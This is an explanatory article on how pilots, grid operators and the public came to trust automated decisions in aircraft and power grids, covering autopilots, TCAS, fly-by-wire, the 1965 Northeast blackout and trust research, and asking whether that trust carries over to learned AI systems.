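# Trust in automated decisions in aircraft and power grids, and whether it carries over to AI

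## What do computers decide in aircraft and power grids, and what is it to trust them?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, including making decisions. Airliners and electric power grids are both heavily automated. On an ordinary flight, computers steer the aircraft along its route, set the engine thrust and, on many types, limit how sharply the pilots can manoeuvre. Across a power grid, automatic devices disconnect damaged lines, adjust power plants every few seconds and, in an emergency, cut power to some customers to keep it on for the rest. Pilots, grid operators, regulators and the public mostly accept this. To judge whether their reasons also hold for artificial intelligence (AI), here chiefly systems that learn their behaviour from data, we first need to know what the existing machines do and what it means to trust one.

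### One flight

Before departure, the crew enters the route into the flight management system, a navigation computer that stores it as a chain of waypoints. The pilots usually take off by hand and engage the autopilot during the climb. Autopilots work on much the same principle in small and large aircraft. *Automated Flight Control*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft, explains it with a simple turn. Air traffic control assigns a heading of 270 degrees, due west, and the pilot turns a knob to 270. The flight director, the computing part of the system, reads the current heading and bank angle, works out which way to turn and how far, and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. Servos (electric actuators) then move the control surfaces.

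The pilot can also use the flight director to compute the turn without engaging the servos. Bars on the display then show the pitch and roll for the turn, and the pilot flies by hand to match them.

When the autopilot is coupled to the flight management system, the aircraft follows the course to the next waypoint, and the computer then switches to the one after it. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a target speed or power setting.

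Each of these decisions is narrow. In heading mode, the autopilot will hold the selected heading regardless of the stored route, in the FAA's words, "until fuel starvation". If a light-aircraft pilot commands a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. The autopilot chooses the bank angle and control movements but not where to go, and its only checks on whether the goal makes sense are those that engineers built in.

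Fly-by-wire limits are such a check. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so the manufacturer can program limits on the pilot's commands. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or load it beyond 2.5 times gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near the limits, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed them. Unlike an autopilot, which the pilot engages for a task and can disengage at once, the Airbus limits apply from take-off without anyone selecting them.

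The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance to airlines, makes pilots responsible for the flight path at all times, and treats the pilot flying as in control of the aeroplane whether the automatic systems are on or off. Each pilot must be able to fly the intended path by hand. In practice, the crew picks the modes and targets, watches the result, and makes the judgments that no mode covers, such as whether to divert around a storm.

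### One minute on the grid

The large generators in an interconnected grid all spin in step. Their common speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and frequency falls; if they draw less, it rises. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the continent's grid standards. Its training text, *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

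Suppose that lightning strikes the line from a large power plant at the start of the minute. Protective relays, which continuously measure current and voltage, detect the short circuit and trip the circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second. That is too fast for an operator to take part. The equipment is safe, but the grid loses the plant's output and the other generators begin to slow.

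For a few seconds, the energy stored in the spinning machines makes up for the lost power while slower equipment responds (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, *Inertia and the Power Grid*, 2020). The slower equipment is the governor, a device on most generating units. In the classic design, two balls whirl on a rotating shaft. When the shaft slows, they sink inward and move a lever, which opens a valve and lets more steam into the turbine. If frequency still falls to 59.5 hertz, less than 1 percent below normal, automatic switches disconnect some customers so that demand fits the remaining supply. This is called underfrequency load shedding, and in Texas it begins at 59.3 hertz.

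Governors stop the fall but do not by themselves bring frequency back to 60. That is the job of automatic generation control, a central program that sends new settings to power plants. The organisation responsible for supply and demand in one area of the grid, its balancing authority, runs the program on a number called area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections, it is

$$\text{ACE} = (I_{\text{actual}} - I_{\text{scheduled}}) + \beta\,(f_{\text{actual}} - f_{\text{scheduled}})$$

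where $I$ is the net power flowing out of the area, $f$ is frequency, and $\beta$ is the area's agreed share of the duty to support frequency, in megawatts per hertz.

The formula lets each area's program respond only to power lost in its own area. Suppose $\beta$ is 1,000 and the failed plant belongs to a neighbour. Frequency drops by 0.02 hertz, and governors in the healthy area send 20 megawatts more than scheduled across the border. ACE in the healthy area is 20 − 20 = 0, so its program doesn't adjust its plants. In the neighbour's area, ACE equals minus the whole lost output, and the program there starts to replace that output. This works exactly only if $\beta$ matches how the governors really respond. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005) required each balancing authority to calculate the error at least every six seconds, and the later *BAL-005-1* keeps the same limit for collecting the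 data.

Computers also make slower decisions in power grids. In regions with wholesale electricity markets, an optimisation program typically runs about every five minutes to find the cheapest combination of plants' offers that meets demand without overloading any line. The grid company then sends out the results as instructions.

Grid operators watch the area control error, keep reserves ready, arrange help from neighbours and control generation by hand if the automatic program fails. The 2005 standard required balancing authorities to run automatic generation control continuously, with a narrow exception, whereas the FAA wants airlines to find occasions for pilots to fly manually so they stay in practice.

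### Degrees of automation

"The computer decides" can describe very different arrangements. An early scheme ranked them on a single scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues that one scale is not enough and separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

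The flight director shows why this helps. The computer gathers the same data and computes the same turn whether the pilot follows the bars or the servos move the controls, so only the last function, carrying out the turn, differs. A protective relay is almost fully automated in all four functions, because a person would be too slow at any of them. Market dispatch heavily automates analysis and selection, but people write the offers it uses, and operators can override its results.

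### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004) opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit they offered. Parasuraman and Riley had named both patterns in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and it includes automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Parasuraman and Riley also assign some of the blame to designers and managers, and use the term abuse for automating a function without regard for how it affects the people who work with it.

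Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because setting it up would take too long. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on how people use AI advice, that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust. Most households are in that position with the grid. Decades of use are therefore evidence that people rely on these systems, but further argument is needed to show that people trust them.

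More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, overtrust exceeds it, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add that good trust is specific. For example, a pilot can reasonably leave the autopilot to hold altitude by itself for an hour but watch it closely in a steep climb.

What could such trust rest on? Lee and See sort the grounds into three.

Performance is what the automation does and has done. A pilot who has seen an autopilot level off at the selected altitude several hundred times has this ground for trust. So does a grid operator in Texas, where the regional standard on governors, Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3*, compares each generating unit's actual response with the expected one from 20 to 52 seconds after a disturbance begins.

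Process is how the automation works and whether its method suits the situation. Pilots can learn the rule behind heading mode and predict the turn before it starts. A grid operator can recompute the area control error on paper.

Purpose covers why designers built the system and whether people use it as intended. An older FAA policy statement describes autopilots on airliners as conveniences that reduce workload and do not relieve the crew of responsibility for the flight path. A crew that treats an autopilot as a replacement pilot is using it outside that purpose, however good its record. Likewise, the exception in the 2005 grid standard let operators suspend automatic generation control when running it would harm the reliability it exists to protect.

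People also infer one ground for trust from another, guessing the method from the record or the intent from the method. According to the research that Lee and See review, trust tends to be stable when it is based on several grounds and can be volatile when it is based on only one.

Learned systems differ most plainly on the process ground. Engineers wrote down the rule for heading mode and the formula for area control error. In machine learning, they instead choose a general mathematical function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable numbers $\theta$, called parameters, and collect examples of inputs $x_i$ with the desired outputs $y_i$. A training program then adjusts the parameters to make the total error on the examples, $\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$, small, where $L$ measures how far each output is from the desired one. To build a program that finds runways in camera images, people mark the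 runway in thousands of pictures, and training adjusts the parameters until the program's answers agree with the marks, without anyone writing a definition of a runway. The engineers can print every parameter but may still be unable to identify which ones handle wet tarmac at dusk. No one has specified what the program should do with a picture unlike any in the collection. The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained the same basic way, with text in place of pictures and often billions of parameters.

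### Who trusts, and what they can see

Pilots and grid operators see the automation's displays and modes, and watch it work for thousands of hours, nearly always in normal conditions. They seldom see the software or the failure analysis. Their experience shapes their attitude to automation. Lee and See cite a finding that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

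Regulators have evidence that operators lack. Before a new airliner enters service, they can demand design documents, test results and calculations of how often a dangerous failure is expected to occur. Afterwards, they can collect incident reports from every airline that flies it. But they are not present on individual flights, and much of their evidence comes from the company seeking approval.

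The public sees almost none of this. Passengers know when their aircraft has arrived, and they read about crashes. They have to place their trust in people and institutions. Lee and See borrow the example of an engineer, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they have judged that engineer's ability. Even the outcomes can be hard for the public to interpret. When underfrequency load shedding cuts power to a street, the households there cannot tell from the outage alone whether the automation failed or worked as designed.

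## How did flight automation come to be accepted, and how long did it take?

Airlines automated flying one task at a time, over about a century. Each task has a date when somebody showed that a machine could do it, a later date when a regulator certified it or passengers first flew with it, and usually a third date when it became routine or compulsory. The gaps between these dates show how long acceptance took. The obstacle to automatic landing was mostly engineering, while the obstacle to the two-person crew was the pilots' union. Hardly anyone objected to the first autopilots.

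### Holding the aircraft level

The idea of automating flight is older than the aeroplane. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) notes that in 1891 Hiram Maxim patented a device for keeping an aircraft stable. The first famous demonstration came on 18 June 1914, at an aircraft safety competition on the Seine near Paris. The American inventor Lawrence Sperry had fitted his biplane with a stabiliser that used gyroscopes, spinning wheels that resist tilting. Of the 57 aircraft in the competition, only his had such a device, according to HistoryNet. The Enterprise Services Center's *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot* says Sperry flew past the crowd with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked out onto the wing. The stunt was also a fair test, because the stabiliser had to correct for the mechanic's weight tipping the aircraft. The National Aviation Hall of Fame's *Lawrence Burst Sperry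 Sr* records a prize of 50,000 francs.

By 1929 the Sperry company had a version of the automatic pilot that could hold a heavy three-engined Ford aircraft on course through wind and fog. Time's *Aeronautics* column explained that when the aircraft tilted, the gyroscopes stayed in place, and the aircraft's movement around them closed electrical contacts. Electromagnets then worked the control surfaces until the aircraft was level and back on its heading. The US War Department declared that the automatic pilot "has arrived".

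The first commercial installation followed in 1931. A newspaper reporter found the equipment in an Eastern Air Transport airliner at the factory and wrote that the company meant to use it in regular service, before Eastern had asked the Department of Commerce for permission. To calm the department, Eastern put on a public flight, which Time's *Aeronautics* column covered that October. The guests walked forward one by one and found the pilot with his legs crossed and his hands behind his head. Normally, he would have been busy correcting for their shifting weight.

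The device's selling point was that it did not tire. Time reported that a fresh pilot made about 50 small corrections a minute and a tired one about 20, while the machine went on correcting at the same rate. Pilots still took off and landed, so they lost only the dullest part of the job. About eighteen months later, Time's *Practiced Robot* called the device a success in principle but said it jerked the aircraft about and strained the controls.

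Wiley Post gave the autopilot its best publicity. He had flown round the world in 1931 with a navigator, Harold Gatty. In July 1933 he did it alone, with a Sperry autopilot holding the aircraft steady while he navigated. He covered 15,596 miles in 7 days, 18 hours and 49 minutes, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Wiley H. Post*, almost a day faster than he and Gatty had managed together. Five years later, Radio News' *Radio Lands Plane* (1938) reported that autopilots flew three-quarters of airlines' level-flight mileage. That is not an official count, but even if it is well off, the autopilot had become ordinary equipment within a decade of its first installation in an airliner.

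### Landing without seeing the runway

Automatic landing took much longer. The US Army first managed it on 23 August 1937 at Wright Field, Ohio, with a Fokker transport. Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Autolanding* describes the plane as an ideal test aircraft because it was slow. Radio News expected airliners to have the equipment "in the near future", but they got it 27 years later.

The army showed that a machine could fly an entire long journey. On the night of 21 September 1947, a four-engined C-54 transport took off by itself from Stephenville, Newfoundland, and landed 12 hours and 5 minutes later at Brize Norton in England. *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948) reports that neither pilot nor navigator interfered with the equipment on the way, and describes a radio compass that switched automatically between preselected frequencies. An emergency crew of nine was on board, according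 to The Press' *Aircraft Flies Atlantic Without a Pilot* (1947). The automatic landings were not yet suitable for passengers. In an account reprinted by This Day in Aviation, a captain in the unit admitted that some were hard and said the army had picked the C-54 because its landing gear could withstand them.

If an autopilot fails in cruise, the crew has time to notice and take over, but if it fails fifty feet above a runway in fog, they have a second or two and can't see the ground. Automatic landing was therefore useful to an airline only if the system could keep working after a fault in its own equipment, even just before touchdown.

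British engineers did much of the work on automatic landing because winter fog kept closing London's airports. The government set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945. The Hawker Siddeley Trident used its research. This jet was built for British European Airways (BEA), which was losing money on diverted and cancelled flights. The Trident's landing system had three channels that computed the same commands in parallel. If one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it and the landing continued. British regulators wanted evidence that automatic landing would cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings.

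On 10 June 1965, a BEA Trident from Paris made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight, at Heathrow in good weather. BEA first accumulated automatic landings in clear conditions, when pilots could watch the automatic system and take over, and only later relied on it in fog. At the end of 1968, French regulators approved another jet, the Caravelle, for landings in very low visibility. The Trident received similar approval in 1972, for runway visibility down to roughly 200 metres. Crews now normally have to let the autopilot land in such weather, but they still make most landings in ordinary weather by hand.

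### Removing the flight engineer

Automatic landing in fog threatened nobody's job, but automating the engine, fuel and electrical systems threatened the job of the flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed them.

From 1948, US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The rule used weight as a rough measure of complexity, which became less accurate as manufacturers automated the systems the engineer looked after. In 1965 the FAA dropped the rule for new designs and instead required manufacturers to show that the proposed crew could handle the workload. It certified the DC-9, a twin-engined jet, for a crew of two pilots that year, and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

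The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, did not consider the matter settled. In 1970 arbitrators required a third crew member in United's 737s for the length of the next union contract. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same aircraft with two, because it operated in fair weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and a presidential board settled the dispute only in 1979. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says that Boeing required three people in the first 737s. The official chronology from 1981 contradicts this and is probably the better source, since it separates the FAA's certificate from what each airline agreed with its pilots.

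The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a stretched DC-9 that the FAA certified for two pilots in 1980. In early 1981 the government promised an independent review as part of an agreement that averted a walkout on 2 March, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general to conduct it. Their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) also covered the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

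ALPA, the pilots' union, argued that a third crew member added a margin of safety when something unexpected happened, such as a pilot falling ill, and could help watch for other aircraft, though it did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe. It expected the new automatic systems to fail more often than their makers promised. It also objected to the FAA's evidence. The manufacturer had timed the physical tasks of flying the DC-9-80, and test pilots had flown it on realistic airline routes and rated the workload, but ALPA said nobody had measured mental workload. It said the FAA should have compared two-person and three-person crews of ordinary airline pilots on whole flights in a simulator.

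Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed the third person's work, and that someone with little to do gets bored and distracts the others. They could also point to fifteen years of experience with jets flown by two-person crews.

The accident record was the best evidence available for comparing two-person and three-person crews, but it was less decisive than both sides claimed. The task force gathered 230 US airline jet accidents from 1971 to 1980 and found 74 in which investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor. Two-person crews had 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures, compared with 1.73 for three-person crews. Per million flight hours, two-person crews had the higher rate, at 1.58 compared with 0.96. Neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant result was a higher total accident rate for three-person crews, which came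 mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747.

Some evidence did favour the union. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. In 37 percent of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported seeing in time to avoid, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first. The task force set these reports aside as unverified and concluded from the record as a whole that two-person crews were "at least as safe". That conclusion is slightly too strong, because 74 accidents are too few to rule out a modest difference. They do make it unlikely that removing the third person had made flying much more dangerous.

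McLucas and colleagues conceded some of ALPA's criticisms about workload but found that no better method of measuring it was generally accepted. They thought the judgment of experienced pilots might be the best measure available, and recommended that the FAA add airline pilots to its certification teams and hire people who understood software. They concluded unanimously that a third crew member in the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

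Pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those who flew in crews of two tended to think they were. This suggests that much of the distrust would fade once pilots had flown the new aircraft, whatever the panel decided. The 767 entered service in 1982 with two pilots, and the long-haul 747-400 followed in 1989. ALPA now defends the two-person crew against proposals to shrink it further.

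### Limits the pilot cannot exceed

The Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, entered service with Air France in April 1988, 16 years after NASA first flew a jet with such controls. Airbus adopted them partly to cut costs, since electrical wiring and computers weigh less than cables and pulleys and let Airbus give different models similar handling. It also wanted to reduce pilot error. Little, writing for History.com, traces the design to 1970s studies that attributed most accidents to people rather than machinery.

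Airbus lets its computers stop a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits, while Boeing leaves the final decision to the pilot. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, and the computers will give the steepest climb they can without stalling or overloading the aircraft. The pilot doesn't have to judge how hard to pull, which helps a lot in a panic. Boeing argues that engineers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may someday need to risk damaging the aircraft to save it. Defenders of this view cite a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, twice what Airbus computers would normally permit, and landed with a badly damaged tail.

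The Airbus rule guards against a common kind of mistake, while the Boeing rule guards against a rare kind of emergency. Regulators certified both, with Boeing's rule certified on the 777, which entered service in 1995. Both rules depend on working sensors, and faulty sensor readings contributed to the loss of Air France 447 in 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

In June 1988, two months after the A320 entered airline service, one flew too low and slow past an air show crowd at Habsheim in France and hit the trees beyond the runway, killing three passengers. French investigators blamed the crew's flying and the captain blamed the aircraft, but airlines kept buying the A320. Ten years later, pilots in an Australian government survey that Gawron summarises said that aircraft were not too automated, although they complained that they did not always know what the autopilot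 was doing.

### When the machine outranks the controller

Collisions and near-collisions led to the next delegation to automation. The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit terrain, was a precedent. US regulators mandated it in 1974, after a series of crashes in which crews had flown working aircraft into the ground. Pilots did not fully trust it at first, according to *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025). They had good reason, because it measured only the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead. Engineers fixed this in the 1990s.

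In 1978 a Boeing 727 and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, and three years later the crew-size task force urged the FAA to make keeping aircraft apart its highest priority. The result was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio signals to the transponders on nearby aircraft, which automatically reply with the aircraft's altitude, and uses the replies to work out whether another aircraft is on a collision course. If so, it first alerts the crew. If the danger persists, it commands a climb or descent, typically less than half a minute before the aircraft would pass closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

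Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype of the collision avoidance system TCAS on scheduled flights in the early 1980s, with its display hidden from the pilots, and let its pilots use the system in 1987. In 1986, an Aeroméxico jet and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people. The accident led Congress to vote in 1987 to require TCAS on larger airliners, and it later set the deadline at the end of 1993. A worldwide requirement took effect in January 2003.

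Pilots still had no clear rule for what to do when TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Under international rules, pilots were to follow TCAS commands but could also use their own judgment, and some manuals gave the controller's instructions priority. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb.

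On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, covering two workstations while some of his warning equipment and telephone lines were out of use for maintenance, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's automated collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands and repeated his instruction. The two aircraft collided as they descended, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

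Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the rules on TCAS, the collision-avoidance system carried on aircraft, had been incomplete and partly contradictory. Leaving pilots free to ignore a TCAS command removed a safeguard, because the command to each crew was safe only if the other crew obeyed its own. Such discretion is usually a safeguard in itself, since a pilot who distrusts a machine can ignore it. A controller's instruction could not substitute for either command, because he had older information and did not know which commands the two systems had coordinated.

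In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation rules, tightened its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must not give that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

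### Landing when nobody can fly

Large airliners carry a second pilot in case the first falls ill, but many small aircraft have only one, and the passengers usually can't fly. In 2019 Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, unveiled a system that can land such a plane without a pilot's help. The FAA certified it the next year, first on a single-engined Piper. A passenger can turn the system on by pressing a button, or it can activate automatically if the pilot appears unresponsive. It selects an airport based on runway length, weather and fuel, sends controllers radio messages about what it is doing, lands, brakes and stops the engine.

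Garmin Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, as McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had fitted the system only that February, according to King Air Magazine. The system activated itself and landed the aircraft near Denver with no injuries. The two pilots were conscious, but Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that they chose to monitor the system instead of disengaging it, because the conditions were complex.

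Garmin designed Autoland for people with no alternative, but its first emergency users were professional pilots who relied on it even though they had one. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes the operator's statement, which praised the pilots for their "exceptional judgment". A single landing is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

### The intervals

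The third date in each row of the table is the least certain, because "routine" is partly a matter of opinion. For autopilots, it is the year of the Radio News estimate; for the two-person crew, the year the 767 entered service; and for fly-by-wire, the year Boeing's version entered service. The three seven-year intervals are a coincidence resulting from these choices.

| Task handed over | Main driver | First demonstration | First certified or passenger use | Routine or mandatory use | Years from demonstration to first use | Years from first use to routine use |
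|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course and level | Pilot fatigue | 1914 | 1931 | 1938 | 17 | 7 |
| Landing in low visibility | Weather | 1937 | 1965 | 1972 | 28 | 7 |
| Flight engineer's work on jets | Cost | No single date | 1965 | 1982 | – | 17 |
| Fly-by-wire control with built-in limits | Cost and pilot error | 1972 (without airliner limits) | 1988 | 1995 | 16 | 7 |
| Collision-avoidance commands | Accidents | About 1981 | 1987 | 1993 (US), 2003 (worldwide) | About 6 | 6 (US), 16 (worldwide) |
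| Emergency landing of small aircraft | Pilot incapacitation | 2019 | 2020 | Not yet; first emergency use 2025 | 1 | – |

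## How did power grids come to depend on automatic control?

Automatic control met much less resistance in power grids than in aviation. At nearly every step in aviation, somebody could object. Pilots could leave the autopilot off, and their union could strike over the flight engineer's seat. On the grid, protective relays replaced no workers, because nobody can clear a short circuit by hand in a tenth of a second. Households bought electricity from the local company and had no say in how it protected its lines.

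### Control at five speeds

Grid control works in layers, and each layer holds the grid steady until the next, slower one can act.

| Layer | Typical response time | In use since | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays | Fractions of a second | Early 1900s | The settings, in advance |
| Turbine governors | Seconds | Before electric grids | How strongly each unit responds, in advance |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Late 1940s | Whether to leave it running |
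| Computer dispatch | Minutes | 1950s (analogue), 1960s (digital) | Costs or offers, and overrides |
| Operators | Minutes to hours | The first power stations | Switching, restoration, emergency orders |

An accident in January 1964 shows the layers working. High winds blew sheet metal into the substation of a Tennessee Valley Authority power plant in Kentucky, causing a short circuit. This cut the plant off from the grid, which lost 1,250 megawatts. Power from neighbouring companies flowed in at once, and frequency fell by only 0.05 hertz. Within four and a half minutes, the authority's other plants had replaced the entire loss. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US electricity regulator of the time, thought such an outcome should be routine on a well-designed grid.

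The fast layers have to be automatic because of how little energy the spinning generators store. Let $S$ be the size of the system in megawatts and $H$ its inertia constant, which is the energy stored in the rotating machines divided by $S$. $H$ comes out in seconds, and the stored energy at the normal frequency $f_0$ is $HS$. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, so a small fall in frequency $\Delta f$ releases about $2HS\,\Delta f/f_0$. If the grid loses an amount of power $\Delta P$, the machines make up the difference out of this store, and frequency initially falls at the rate

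$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

If a European grid, which runs at 50 hertz, has $H$ = 4 seconds and loses 5 percent of its supply, its frequency falls at 50 × 0.05 / (2 × 4), or about 0.31 hertz per second. Without any response, it would reach 49 hertz, the level at which European grids begin disconnecting customers, in about 3.2 seconds.

With an inertia constant $H$ of four seconds, the machines hold enough energy to supply the whole grid for four seconds, but they can give up only about 4 percent of it before frequency reaches 49 hertz. In practice, governors start to act before then and slow the fall. However, wind and solar plants have little or no inertia, according to IEEE's *Automatic generation control*. If $H$ falls to 2, the time to 49 hertz halves from 3.2 seconds to 1.6, which is hardly enough for an operator to read an alarm.

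### Before the computers

Early power stations protected their circuits with fuses, which melt when the current is too high. In the first decades of the twentieth century, engineers replaced the fuses on high-voltage lines with relays and circuit breakers, which could distinguish between kinds of fault and close the circuit again afterwards. Fuses also work automatically, so engineers were replacing one automatic device with a better one. Governors, which automatically regulate an engine's speed, were even older. Steam engines had used them since the eighteenth century.

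Linking companies together made control harder, because they needed a rule for who should act when their common frequency dropped. At first they commonly gave one power station the job of holding frequency while dispatchers managed the flows between companies by telephone. Nathan Cohn and R. Brandt then independently proposed the rule behind area control error, under which each company corrects only its own imbalance. *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control* (2020) dates the rule's successful use to the late 1940s.

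The rule needs only measurements that a company can make on its own territory. A company could therefore join its neighbours without letting them control its power plants, which probably made agreement easier. It still had to trust its neighbours to do their share, but it could check whether they did. Large interconnections record each area's accumulated deviations from schedule, as IEEE describes, so a company that regularly relies on the others can be identified.

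Power companies automated dispatch, the division of demand among plants, to save fuel. If we ignore losses and limits on the lines, the total cost is lowest when one more megawatt-hour would cost the same at every plant. If it costs $20 at one plant and $25 at another, moving some output to the first plant saves money. Analogue computers, which represent quantities such as cost and output as voltages, did this calculation in the 1950s, and digital computers began to replace them in the 1960s.

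### The evening of 9 November 1965

Five lines carried power north from the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls towards Toronto. At 5:16 p.m. on 9 November 1965, a backup relay disconnected one of them because the line was carrying more power than the relay's setting allowed, although nothing was wrong with the line. The plant's owner, Ontario Hydro, had set the relays in 1963 to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below what the lines could carry, so that the relays would detect faults further away. It had decided that it needed this broader backup protection after a circuit breaker at the plant failed to open during a fault in 1956, causing a regional outage.

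In 1963 the lines carried much less than 375 megawatts. By November 1965, breakdowns at a new steam plant had forced Ontario to import more power, and the average flow on the line had reached 356 megawatts. An ordinary fluctuation then pushed the flow past the 375-megawatt setting. Ontario Hydro's officials told the Federal Power Commission that the system's operators had not known about the setting.

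The power shifted to the other four lines, pushing them past their own relay settings, and they tripped within about two and a half seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had been serving Canada reversed direction and surged into New York State. Four seconds after the first relay operated, the region's grid had broken into separate pieces.

No operator could have intervened in those four seconds, but the collapse took another seven to twelve minutes in New York City, Albany and New England. On paper, these areas had enough reserve, about 1,650 megawatts against a shortage of roughly 1,100. Most of that reserve was in steam plants, which cannot raise their output quickly. Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, had nearly a third of its reserve in a single unit, which had added only 110 of its 350 spare megawatts by the time the system failed.

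The system operator at Consolidated Edison had full authority to disconnect some customers or to cut the ties that were draining the city's power. Under the guidelines for interconnected companies, operators were to keep the systems together if at all possible, and they had no standing instruction on the frequency at which to stop trying. The instruments may also have been unclear. The operator did not decide immediately, and a later attempt to cut the main tie failed. By 5:28 most of the region was dark. The blackout affected about 30 million people.

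It is hard to blame the operator much, because the job was to black out part of New York on purpose within minutes, while neighbouring companies needed help. The Federal Power Commission thought that a timely disconnection might have saved the rest of the city, but it left open whether such decisions should depend on automatic devices or on operators with more precise criteria. The industry mostly chose automatic devices, and underfrequency load shedding became standard across North America in the following years.

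A relay had started the blackout by operating exactly as Ontario Hydro had set it, yet the companies responded by installing more relays. They had little choice about how fast protection had to act, but they could coordinate their settings better, since one company's setting had turned out to endanger all the others.

The regulator could not have ordered any of this. Its chairman, Joseph Swidler, said a few days after the blackout that it had "only limited powers at best", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Swidler Says FPC Unable to Overhaul* (1965). It had no specific responsibility for the reliability of interstate power and had approved neither the equipment nor the operating practices that failed. President Johnson wanted the companies to continue their work until widespread failures were "not only improbable but impossible" (The American Presidency Project), but the commission told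 him that there could be no absolute assurance. The United States made reliability standards compulsory only in 2007, after a larger blackout in 2003.

The blackout was only partly responsible for bringing computers into control centres, though accounts of this period sometimes credit it with doing so. Before the blackout, Consolidated Edison had already planned a dispatch computer, and the upstate company Niagara Mohawk was due to receive both an analogue frequency controller and a digital computer. The blackout gave companies another reason to buy such equipment, unrelated to fuel costs. Two decades later, Invention & Technology's *Learning from the Big Blackouts* described control centres as more computerised and in tighter control of power flows, but called the companies' success in preventing outages mixed.

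### Working out the state of the grid

Computers made it possible to test the grid against failures that had not happened yet. In the mid-1960s, engineers wanted a program that would take live measurements, calculate the flow on every line, and check whether losing any one line would overload the rest. Anjan Bose, a specialist in control-centre software, recounts in his foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024) that the program could not find a solution when given all the measurements. Every meter is slightly wrong, so no set of voltages matched all the readings.

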